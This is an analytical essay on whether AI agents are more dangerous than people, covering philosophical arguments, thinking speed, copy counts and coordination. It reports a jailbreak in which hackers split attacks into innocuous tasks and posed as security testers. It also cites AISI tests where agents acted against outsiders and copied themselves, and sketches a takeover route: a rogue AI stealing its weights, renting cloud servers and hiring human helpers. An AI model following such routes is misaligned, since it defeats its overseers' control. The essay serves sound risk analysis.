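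Deutsch applies the parity argument only to AGIs, which he distinguishes sharply from the AI of his day, so the argument may not cover some dangerous machines. He explains that chess engines improved as programmers confined their search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards checkmate. An AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or could refuse to play. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. According to a summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. He told Hellermark and Söderström that language models were going in a great direction, but not towards AGI.

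People who disagree about whether today's systems create explanations can still agree that some of them can break into a server. The agents' behavior in AISI's hacking tests is worrying whether or not they were people in Deutsch's sense. Deutsch treats the safety of ordinary AI as a more boring problem, like setting a standard for driverless cars. People first debate politically how safe the cars must be, and then engineers build them to meet that standard. If the company's agent is not an AGI, its safety depends on whether engineers can meet such a standard, which universality does not affect.

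### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's argument against alarm applies even if machines aren't people. Humans compete for power and status partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A machine has no such ancestors, so we shouldn't assume that a very intelligent one would want to rule us. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

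On one view, artificial minds could be less dangerous than people in one important way, because they might lack some human motives for doing harm. A human administrator might wreck a company's servers because a rival got the promotion she wanted, or steal to pay off gambling debts. An artificial agent with no interest in rank or gambling would not have these motives.

Pinker used a version of this argument against Deutsch on Walker's podcast. He said that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, an idea he traced back to the philosopher David Hume, and so he asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. People once claimed, falsely, that human slaves were happy and had no particular desire for autonomy. Pinker said the same claim might be true of a machine if nobody had programmed it to want anything else.

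Deutsch answered that a machine can't be both creative and obedient. His example was a hypothetical machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity, but unable to think about uranium. It could never have invented nuclear power, and nobody knew then that uranium would be needed. Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge would have to be unrestricted, but asked why its goals would have to be too. Deutsch replied that it would have to choose between steam, electrochemical and solar power, and so would need values it could change.

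This example doesn't fully support Deutsch's argument. The machine could give up on steam and try solar power because it still wanted electricity, so it would have changed its means but not its end. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he also argues that forcing a person's creativity into one obsessive channel makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. As evidence he cites prehistory, when he believes societies trained their children so thoroughly to conform that hardly anyone invented anything for hundreds of thousands of years. This account is speculative, since these people left no written records. Even if single-minded agents do eventually fail, they could do a lot of damage before a difficulty stopped them.

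Pinker has a good answer to the fear that machines will inherit our drives, but not to the fear that they will seek power for other reasons. Bostrom also separates goals from intelligence, but this alarms him, because an agent with no urge to dominate can still want power as a means to something else. A blogger at The Deep Dish collected readers' objections to an article on AI doom, including "Agents don't need survival instincts to be dangerous". AISI's tests are a modest example. The agents acted against outsiders while trying to solve a hacking challenge, which we can explain without assuming they were ambitious.

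Machines might also acquire humanlike drives without evolving them. Amodei describes how language models pick up humanlike characters from writing, and that writing is full of envy, scheming and revenge. A model could learn to act out a grudge about a promotion even though none of its ancestors competed for rank. Selection could also begin among machines. If agents could copy themselves with small variations, those best at finding computers to run on and avoiding deletion would become more common, even if no one had designed them to survive.

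Pinker is also confident because he sees safety as part of good engineering. A car has brakes and a steering wheel, he says, because it is meant to do what the driver wants, not as an added safety measure. He calls it preposterous that an AI might eliminate cancer by exterminating humanity. Walker objected that we should worry about the least competent developers rather than typical ones, and that a race to build AGI rewards those who cut corners. Pinker answered that building sophisticated systems takes large networks of people, so their development is subject to the ordinary constraints on any company.

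That answer is somewhat persuasive about a teenager in a basement, Pinker's own example, but less so about a careful company that misjudges its product. Engineers design a car's brakes and know how they work, but training can give a model a goal its developers didn't intend, as it did with the agent that ignored the coin.

### Searle on malice without consciousness

Pinker accepts that machines can have goals. Searle denied even this when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). Levine concludes from this, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, that because computers have no will, they endanger us only when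 people misuse them, as fire and nuclear reactions do.

Searle is best known for a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to string together characters in reply. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

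In the review he made a similar argument about motives. He accepted that a computer could fly planes, drive cars and win at chess without being conscious. But he argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its malice is real, and that malice can't be real without consciousness. A writer for Oxford University Press's blog quotes this passage and says the argument fails even if we accept the Chinese room argument.

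A small change to the thought experiment supports the writer's view. Suppose the papers coming into the room are a bank's account records and the characters going out are payment orders. With a good enough rulebook, the person inside could empty every account without knowing that money was involved. The bank's customers would lose as much as if a malicious thief had robbed them.

Searle's own example of chess also counts against him. A chess program anticipates and blocks the moves of an opponent who is trying hard to stop it, and still wins. If appropriate behaviour is enough to win at chess, it is hard to see why a machine would need consciousness to get round a security team.

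Searle could reply that whoever wrote the rulebook robbed the bank, so the danger still comes from human misuse. That reply works when someone wrote the harmful rules on purpose, but nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, and its developers may not know about the harmful ones. Nobody told the agents in AISI's tests to act against outsiders, so "misuse" is a poor description of what happened.

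Searle's claim may be true but narrow. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as dismissing the fear of computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". If only a conscious being can intend something, an unconscious computer can't do that, but it could still destroy us unintentionally. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Vinding quotes in *Consciousness*, covers any intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly leaves open whether it is conscious. This helps explain why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, judged in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas.

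### Self-maintenance

In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), published in the journal *Organisms*, Ali Hossaini of King's College London also denies that present machines have purposes of their own, but his argument, which draws on biology, ends in a warning. He begins with the difference between bacteria and viruses. A bacterium takes in energy and uses it to maintain itself and reproduce. A virus does nothing until it gets inside a living cell, so biologists usually don't count it as alive.

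Drawing on the work of the biologist Stuart Kauffman, Hossaini defines an autonomous agent as one that can reproduce, capture energy for its own metabolism, and make the compounds its metabolism needs. Its first aim is to stay alive, and Hossaini thinks that hostility and docility both come from this aim. A software agent works towards goals that somebody else gave it. He argues that making it more intelligent wouldn't change that, because intelligence doesn't in itself motivate behaviour.

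Hossaini thinks a machine could be dangerous without being intelligent, and points out that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do. Evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligence, and simple creatures can do surprisingly difficult things. Bees can solve number problems by the way they fly past a target, apparently with no concept of number. A slime mould can tackle a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998 researchers reported that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by the limits of its vision, movement and memory. If a machine like this could also make its own replacements, Hossaini writes, it could spread and do widespread harm.

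Hossaini and Searle draw nearly opposite conclusions from the lack of purposes in present machines. Hossaini's dangerous machine would need no consciousness and hardly any intelligence. But one of his own examples suggests that it might not need self-maintenance either. He compares such machines to smallpox, a virus that couldn't feed itself and killed millions of people using the energy and machinery of their own cells. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, similarly runs on its victims' electricity.

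The biological argument is more useful as a reminder of how much today's AI depends on people. Unlike a bacterium, which repairs itself, a data centre needs power, cooling, spare parts and staff. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would stop working soon afterwards. This dependence gives people ways to intervene, and it would give a capable AI a reason to keep them alive until it had robots to replace them. It is much weaker protection against takeover than against extinction. An AI that could pay, trick or threaten enough people could get them to maintain its hardware, just as dictators rely on others for food and repairs.

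Hossaini recommends engineering standards that would restrict machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, energy audits to look for unexplained activity on networks, and containment plans modelled on those for epidemics. The audits might catch an agent running where it shouldn't. The restriction would not block an easier route, which is to rent computers from a cloud provider that supplies the electricity. The company's agent can already approve payments and open accounts with such a provider, so if it also got hold of its own weights, it could run another copy there.

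## The view that digital minds are a distinct danger, and the evidence on speed

People who think digital minds are a distinct danger argue that software can have abilities that no person has, so a digital mind with bad goals could do harm that a person with the same goals could not. If the company's administrator and its AI agent both wanted to ruin the company, the agent might work many times faster, and someone could make it more capable by changing its code.

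Sotala made the case in a 2012 survey that sorts the advantages of digital minds into four groups. One is hardware. A digital mind can move to a faster computer and think more thoughts in the same time, or to a larger one and consider more at once. Another is self-improvement, because a mind with access to its own code could rewrite the parts that work badly. Digital minds could also cooperate better than people, by copying themselves, passing on skills as files and sharing one set of goals. Finally, they might be free of human handicaps.

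Some of these handicaps are ordinary. When people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. They also tend to believe whatever helps them win allies. And they treat other minds as if they were human, which could make them bad at predicting a machine, especially one that keeps changing itself. But digital minds may have such faults too, and today's language models do make confident mistakes.

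Large organisations already have some of the advantages on Sotala's list. James Bach argued in 2010 that governments and corporations are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would increase their power without changing its nature. Sotala answers that an organisation can add people but can't make them think faster or redesign their minds, and that it tends to become less efficient as it grows. If he is right, speed and self-modification are two of the clearest ways a digital mind could differ from a large organisation.

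### From having advantages to overpowering people

An agent can have many advantages over people and still be unable to overpower them. In a commentary on Sotala's survey for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the argument that connects the two. It concerns AI that is more intelligent than any human, and it goes roughly like this:

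1. If something is vastly more powerful than us and its goals conflict with ours, it will probably be our doom.
2. Any AI more intelligent than us will probably be vastly more powerful than us.
3. Its goals will probably conflict with ours.
4. So if anyone creates such an AI, we are probably doomed.

The advantages Sotala describes support the claim about power, which Danaher calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis. Danaher notes that without this claim, an AI with hostile goals would be no more worrying than a hostile person with the same means.

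Danaher thinks the advantages make a reasonably strong case but are "not quite enough in themselves", because they also have to be of the right kind. A machine that remembers every customer's birthday has an advantage over a human administrator, but that advantage wouldn't help it take over anything. It would need to be much better than people at something that brings control, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or making money. Its lead would also have to outweigh people's existing advantages, including their numbers, weapons and control of the power supply. The argument also seems to depend on the AI's opponents not having equally fast software.

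The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on three steps that are each only probable. Suppose such an AI has a 70% chance of being vastly more powerful than us, a 70% chance of having conflicting goals if it is, and a 70% chance of dooming us if both are true. The chance of doom by this route is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is appalling but less than even.

### Editing a mind

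If an AI could keep improving itself, a small advantage might grow into a decisive one. Sotala describes several changes it might make. It could read a paper about a faster method for something it already does, and switch to it. It could add a specialised module, perhaps one that let it perceive the structure of code as directly as people perceive colour. It could also remove its boredom or fatigue, if it had any.

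Better algorithms alone can make computation much faster. Sotala cites a government report on a test problem in production planning, which computers could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a further factor of roughly 43,000.

A digital mind could also experiment on itself in a way that people can't. It could make thousands of copies, edit each one differently, test them over a long period, and delete those that hadn't improved. A person trying a drug to improve her memory has only one brain to test it on, and she may not be able to undo any damage.

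Sotala emphasises that how well this would work depends on how intelligible minds are. Intelligence may follow from a compact theory, as the behaviour of moving bodies follows from relativity, and a mind that understood the theory could work out which changes would help. But intelligence may be more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tricks that each help with one kind of problem. Each improvement might then take a long search and bring only a small gain. Sotala also mentions Loosemore's argument that there may be no way to derive a mind's overall behaviour mathematically from the behaviour of its parts. If so, nobody could calculate what an edit would do, and improvement would require slower trial and error.

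Today's neural networks seem fairly hard to understand, since even their developers usually can't tell what changing one weight would do. Trial and error can work without that understanding, but only with good tests. The agent that ignored the coin would have passed any number of tests in which the coin stayed in its usual spot. An AI that edited itself could likewise keep a change that raised its scores but altered its goals.

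Sotala warns that a mind that changes its own motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or may delude itself into thinking it has achieved them, which is known as wireheading. An agent that cared about its goals would therefore have a reason to edit itself slowly and carefully. To edit itself at all, it would need access to its own code and weights, which the company's agent doesn't have.

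### Why a fast chip is not a fast mind

Speed is easier to measure than self-improvement, but people can easily measure the wrong thing. They often compare the speeds of neurons and chips. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, fire only a few times a second on average. The cells that carry signals out of the eye can fire about 50 times a second when strongly stimulated. An ordinary computer processor goes through around three billion steps a second, which makes it tens of millions to a billion times faster than these cells.

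But that ratio compares individual parts, and thinking uses a great many of them. Zheng and Meister put the number of connections between neurons in the brain at about $10^{14}$. If each connection carries three signals a second, the brain handles $3 \times 10^{14}$ signals every second, most of them in parallel. A processor that ran 3 billion steps a second and dealt with one signal at each step would need 100,000 seconds, more than a day, to handle one second of the brain's signals. It would think 100,000 times more slowly than the brain even though its parts were a billion times as fast. Real AI chips do far better because they perform many operations at each step, and an AI need not imitate neurons at all. Still, nobody can infer how fast a machine thinks from how fast its chips run.

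It is more useful to compare what people and machines produce. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Their example is a skilled typist copying an English text at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, since English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. So the typist's rate is

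$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Tasks that involve no typing give similar rates. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about $2^{226}$ possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits a second. The rates Zheng and Meister list for other activities range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising strings of zeros and ones, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

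These rates count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the outcome, while pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't count. The brain handles much more than 10 bits a second internally, and the colour-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit over a billion bits a second.

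### Half a million lines in 11 days

A recent programming project allows an estimate of a machine's rate in the same way. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model running at peak. When one copy wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes. Sumner puts the cost at about \$165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

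Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But the new version seems to work. He reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, looked inside Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

Before Sumner accepted the new code, the copies had produced 690 million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. That averages about 730 tokens a second, or about 11 a second for each copy if all 64 ran throughout. A token is roughly four characters of English, so at one bit per character each copy produced about 45 bits a second, some four times the typist's rate. This estimate is crude, because code isn't English and fewer copies ran for much of the time, so each was probably faster. The typist was also only copying, while the model had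 to work out what to write. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the gap between the model and the typist is far smaller than the gap in speed between chips and neurons.

Sumner's guess about human engineers also suggests that the individual copies were not especially fast. Three engineers who each worked 1,800 hours in the year would put in 5,400 hours, while 64 copies working day and night for 11 days would put in about 16,900, so a copy achieved only a third as much per hour as an engineer. If only 20 copies had been running on average, their hourly output would have been about equal to the engineers'. So the project probably finished about 33 times sooner mainly because many copies worked at once and none of them slept.

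The project also suited AI well. Bun already had automatic tests that made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the copies could quickly find out whether their code worked. But they still needed supervision. Two minutes into the main run, copies that shared one set of files began undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

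METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes another well-known measure of AI progress, called the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Longer horizons mean that models can be trusted with bigger jobs, and dangerous jobs are often big. The horizon does not measure how fast a model works, although the two are easily confused. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, but it might spend ten minutes or two days on each.

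### What faster thinking can't hurry

Even an AI that thought 100 times as fast as people would not do everything 100 times as fast. Sotala draws on a law from computing that Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. It concerns programs that can only partly be split among many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks that are only partly thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of the time, and it becomes $n$ times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

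$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}.$$

For example, if thinking takes 90% of the time a task requires and becomes 100 times faster, the whole task runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9.2, times faster. Instant thinking would raise this only to 10, because the rest of the task would take as long as before.

| Share of the task that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
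|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The Bun project had a limit of this kind. The copies wrote the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. They then spent about 12 hours on roughly 1,600 errors that stopped the code from running, and most of the remaining time getting it to pass the tests. If they had written the code instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days.

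Laboratory work involves longer waits, much as Deutsch's astronomer has to wait for satellite data. If growing cultures takes five of the ten months needed to make a biological weapon, instant thinking would still leave those five months. Factories also have to wait for parts and for machines to assemble them.

Factories also affect an old argument about how fast digital minds could become. Chalmers describes it in *The Singularity* (2010) and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human-level AI systems take two years to design computers that are twice as fast. Running on the new computers, they double the speed again in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. These times add up to four years, when their speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out but thinks their speed could still go far beyond the human level.

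Now suppose that manufacturing takes a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, and never gets faster. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, approaching a minimum of about ten weeks. Speed would no longer become infinite. A fixed delay can therefore slow this process a great deal and still leave people very little time to adjust.

Chalmers also doesn't count a mind as more intelligent just because it runs faster. A burglar whose methods can't open a safe still won't open it if he tries them 100 times as fast. So a speed-up is most dangerous in an agent that could already succeed given enough time.

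Capabilities could jump suddenly even if design did not keep speeding up. Sotala points out that computers may improve for years before anyone works out how to write a digital mind, so the first one would have far more computing power than it needed. He adds that a digital mind could be weak for a long time until a breakthrough made it strong, so a decade without incident would not prove that we were safe.

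Amdahl's law applies to a fixed task, but a fast agent might choose a different one. Sotala cites John Gustafson's observation that people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems. A thief who thinks 100 times as fast as other thieves can't make a bank clear a payment sooner, but he can prepare frauds against 50 other banks while he waits. Similarly, a fast scientist might plan her experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

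### Waiting for people

Some of the most important delays come from people. Suppose the company's agent takes 30 minutes to prepare each payment and an employee takes another 3 minutes to approve it. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, each payment takes 3.3 minutes instead of 33. The employee, who used to spend 3 minutes in every 33 on approvals, now spends 3 in every 3.3. If the company adds a second agent, she can't keep up, and the company has to make the agents wait, hire more people or check less.

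*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company under what it calls a "2x mandate". The share of code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The study concludes that the company kept pace by bypassing its human reviewers, who did not become faster.

The people who reviewed AI-written changes seem to have taken them seriously. They left about 9% more comments on these changes, which took about 22% longer overall to go through. There is no clear sign that quality collapsed. The number of changes that each developer later reversed rose by a factor of 1.4, while the total number of changes rose by a factor of 1.8. But reversals are an imperfect test because somebody has to notice a fault first. If the figures all apply to the same period, the number of changes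 per developer that no human reviewed grew about fivefold. This would have given a person or an AI many more places to hide something harmful in the company's code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no detectable AI involvement. The rate for changes with detectable AI involvement was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The gap may therefore have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat its work. For a group the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% at the start of 2024, before such AI tools were in use.

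### An espionage campaign at machine speed

Criminals and spies also have to decide how much to check. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. To get round Claude's training, the hackers split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

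Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

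At that pace, human approval hardly slowed the hackers down. Based on the longest times in the first example, people accounted for 10 of the 250 minutes. If Claude had worked 100 times faster, the step would have taken 12.4 minutes, about a twentieth of the time, and people would still have accounted for 10 of those minutes. Hackers would then be strongly tempted to stop approving each step.

Anthropic also reports that Claude made thousands of requests at the busiest times, several per second, and treats this as proof that it was acting on its own and not just advising people. No person could work at that rate, but ordinary scanning software can, and several copies of Claude were running at once. The rate is therefore good evidence of automation but little evidence of how fast any one copy was thinking.

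Outsiders have questioned the claim about the AI's share of the work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the campaign, but its description is so close to Anthropic's that it adds little independent support. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time the AI had saved.

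### When speed adds danger

Speed adds danger when it lets an agent finish doing harm before people can notice and respond. People can already do some kinds of harm that quickly. The administrator could wipe the servers with a single command, and an agent 100 times as fast would save only the few seconds she would need to type it. Other harms take so long that even a large speed-up would leave time to stop them. If an army of robots would take 20 years to build and AI cut this to two, people would still have a good chance of noticing the factories.

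The harms to worry about are those in between. Suppose the administrator would need 50 hours to steal all of the company's customer records, and the security team would need 10 hours to notice the theft and lock her account. She would get away with about a fifth of the records. An agent ten times as fast would finish in five hours and get them all, and an agent 1,000 times as fast would get no more.

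In the GTG-1002 campaign, each of these steps took the AI a few hours. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent and banned accounts as it found them. If the hackers' AI had been ten times faster, they could have attempted many more break-ins before losing access. In AISI's hacking tests, however, a human reviewer was fast enough to block the most serious attempt.

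Defenders can use fast software too. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation. A program that locked an account after 100 suspicious downloads could stop either of the company's workers within seconds. Responses that require many people to agree, such as passing a law or calling out the army, are harder to speed up. A takeover completed before a government could meet would be especially hard to reverse.

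People can also slow the agent down. Zheng and Meister mention that in tournaments of the video game StarCraft, machines may play against people only if they act no faster than a human player can. The company could similarly hold each large payment for a day. The agent might still set up a fraud in a second, but the accountant would have that day to find it.

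## How many copies can run, and whether they act together

An agent that thinks no faster than a person could still do a great deal of harm if enough copies of it ran at once. The number of possible copies is the available computing power divided by what one copy needs. If the computers can perform $R$ operations a second, and one copy needs $r$ operations a second to work at human speed, then the number of copies is

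$$N = \frac{R}{r}.$$

Suppose the company rents computers that perform $10^{16}$ operations a second, and one copy of its agent needs $10^{14}$ to run at human speed. The company can run 100 copies at human speed or roughly 10 copies at ten times human speed. Running more copies and running them faster both use the same computers, so assuming the largest possible number of copies at the highest possible speed counts the hardware twice.

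### From one model to a population

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated in 2022 how large this number could become, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI would need, he assumed $10^{30}$ operations to train the model and $10^{14}$ operations a second to run one copy. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for

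$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population, of which it would be 5% to 10%, and with the US armed forces, which it would outnumber by more than 100 to one. The figure is so large because training takes vastly more computing than running, and a developer that has just finished training still has the computers.

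The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. Computers that did $10^{30}$ operations of training in a year could run about 300 million copies. If they did the same work in four months, they could run three times as many.

Karnofsky chose his inputs to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run would use about ten times as much computing as she expected to be available by 2036. He notes that her central assumptions would give even more copies, but at a later date.

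The cost is one reason for doubt. In 2021 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations, so a training run of this size would have cost \$10 trillion, about a tenth of everything the world produced that year. It is also unclear whether 300 million copies could do the work of 300 million people. Somebody has to decide what each copy will do, put the tasks in order and stop the copies from getting in one another's way. Most firms would struggle if even 1,000 new office workers arrived at once. A design for a medicine or a weapon is also of little use until someone has tested and manufactured it.

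But an attack would not need hundreds of millions of copies. A few hundred thousand skilled hackers working together would alarm any government, and hardware from 2025 might already be enough for that many. Nvidia's B200, a chip made for AI data centres, can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, so 100,000 of them can perform $2 \times 10^{20}$. With Karnofsky's running cost, they could run

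$$N = \frac{2 \times 10^{20}}{10^{14}} = 2\ \text{million copies}.$$

This is an upper limit, because real programs leave chips idle much of the time. It roughly matches Amodei's "millions of copies". But his imaginary country, with 50 million inhabitants thinking at ten times human speed, would need 250 such data centres working at full capacity.

By far the shakiest input is the computing that one copy needs. The estimates that Sotala collected differ so much that the same 100,000 chips could hold a population larger than China's or a village:

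| Operations a second for one copy | Where the figure comes from | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{11}$ | Lowest guesses for AGI | 2 billion |
| $10^{14}$ | Human-level AI in Cold Takes | 2 million |
| $10^{18}$ | Low end of the likeliest range for a brain emulation | 200 |
| $10^{25}$ | High end of that range | None at human speed |

Prices give a rough check that doesn't depend on these guesses. Sumner's bill for translating Bun was \$165,000 over 11 days, which is \$234 a day per copy if all 64 ran throughout, and more if they didn't. At that rate, a million copies would cost about \$85 billion a year. The largest technology companies could afford that, but an agent funded by stolen credit cards could not.

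### Copying without permission

A company can run as many copies of its agent as it can pay for. An agent trying to copy itself against the company's wishes would have to obtain its own weights, find and pay for computers that could run them, and avoid being caught. The largest models couldn't run on an ordinary office laptop because they need specialised chips with a lot of memory.

A large population of copies would be hard to hide. A hundred thousand B200 chips draw about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, not counting cooling. A small population would be much easier to hide, since 100 copies would need only five chips by Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy uses, as long as the chips had enough memory. A cloud provider might mistake them for an ordinary customer.

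Karnofsky also worries that if people cautiously limited how many human-level AI systems they ran, plenty of computers would remain for a rogue system to rent. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, described this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". On Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a single AI that breaks into enough servers to make a few copies, finds human helpers, makes money and rents more servers, while looking from outside like an ordinary trading firm. Each step is plausible, but the AI would have to get through all of them before anyone noticed, and it would have the fewest resources during the early steps.

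In controlled settings, AISI has tested AI models on individual steps they would need to complete to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. The success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. If copying itself took five steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time, though an agent that could retry would do better.

Deutsch points out that a clone would compete with the original for computers and work. That should deter an agent that cares about its own prospects from copying itself, but not one that cares only about some result in the world, such as more digits of pi, because a copy working towards that result would be a good use of a spare computer. Whether copying serves an agent's goals therefore depends partly on whether the copies will work together.

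### Learning once for everybody

Copies can also share what they learn more easily than people can. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this is the main reason to expect digital minds to overtake us.

Suppose a developer starts $n$ identical copies of a network, each with the same weights $w$, and gives each copy different material to study. One reads invoices and another reads server logs. Each copy works out how its weights should change in order to do better on its own material. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes that copy $i$ proposes, the developer can give every copy the new weights

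$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

Copies of a neural network can average their weights, which gives each copy something of what all the others learned. This works because the copies are identical, so the millionth weight does the same job in every one. Two people can't average the connections in their brains, since no connection in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. One has to explain and the other has to practise until she gets similar results, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He adds that knowledge stored in the quirks of a particular piece of analogue hardware would also be hard to transfer.

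Copies of a model can share information much faster than people can. Someone who taught for 2,000 hours a year at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second would pass on 72 million bits a year. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, which would take that teacher more than 200,000 years to dictate. The comparison exaggerates the models' advantage, because most of those bits are not separate facts and nobody teaches by dictating brain connections. But Hinton may well be right that pooled learning is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

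Developers use pooled learning mainly while they are training a model. Once the model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed. If one copy of a company's agent finds that a supplier is sending false invoices, the other copies won't have that information unless the first copy sends it to them or the developer trains the model again. So deployed copies currently share discoveries much as people do, through messages and files, though they can write and read them faster.

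### Free riders and copies

A thousand burglars who could not agree on a plan would be less dangerous than ten who could. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of people often fail to act together even when every member would gain. Suppose 1,000 workers would each gain \$100 from a successful protest. Joining costs each worker \$20 in lost wages and raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, so a worker who joins gives up \$20 to increase her own expected gain by 10 cents. If she is selfish, she will stay at home and hope that the others go, and if they all do the same, the protest will fail. Groups can overcome this problem with pay, punishment or loyalty, but these take effort to organise.

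Sotala argues in his survey that exact copies of a digital mind could share one set of goals and have no private interests that would tempt them to leave shared work to others. He cites Shulman, who argued in 2010 that copies of a single brain emulation could form something like a superorganism, whose members would accept deletion for the good of the rest, as a bee dies defending the hive. Hinton suggests that digital minds should also be less prone to religion and wars, since they are effectively immortal and did not evolve. He thinks we would be unlikely to stop one that wanted to take control.

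But identical weights don't guarantee identical interests, just as identical twins can compete for the last slice of cake because they have the same tastes. Suppose training has given the company's agent the goal of clearing requests. The copies share a goal if each is trying to clear the company's whole queue, but if each is trying to clear its own queue, their goals differ, and one might take computing time that another needs.

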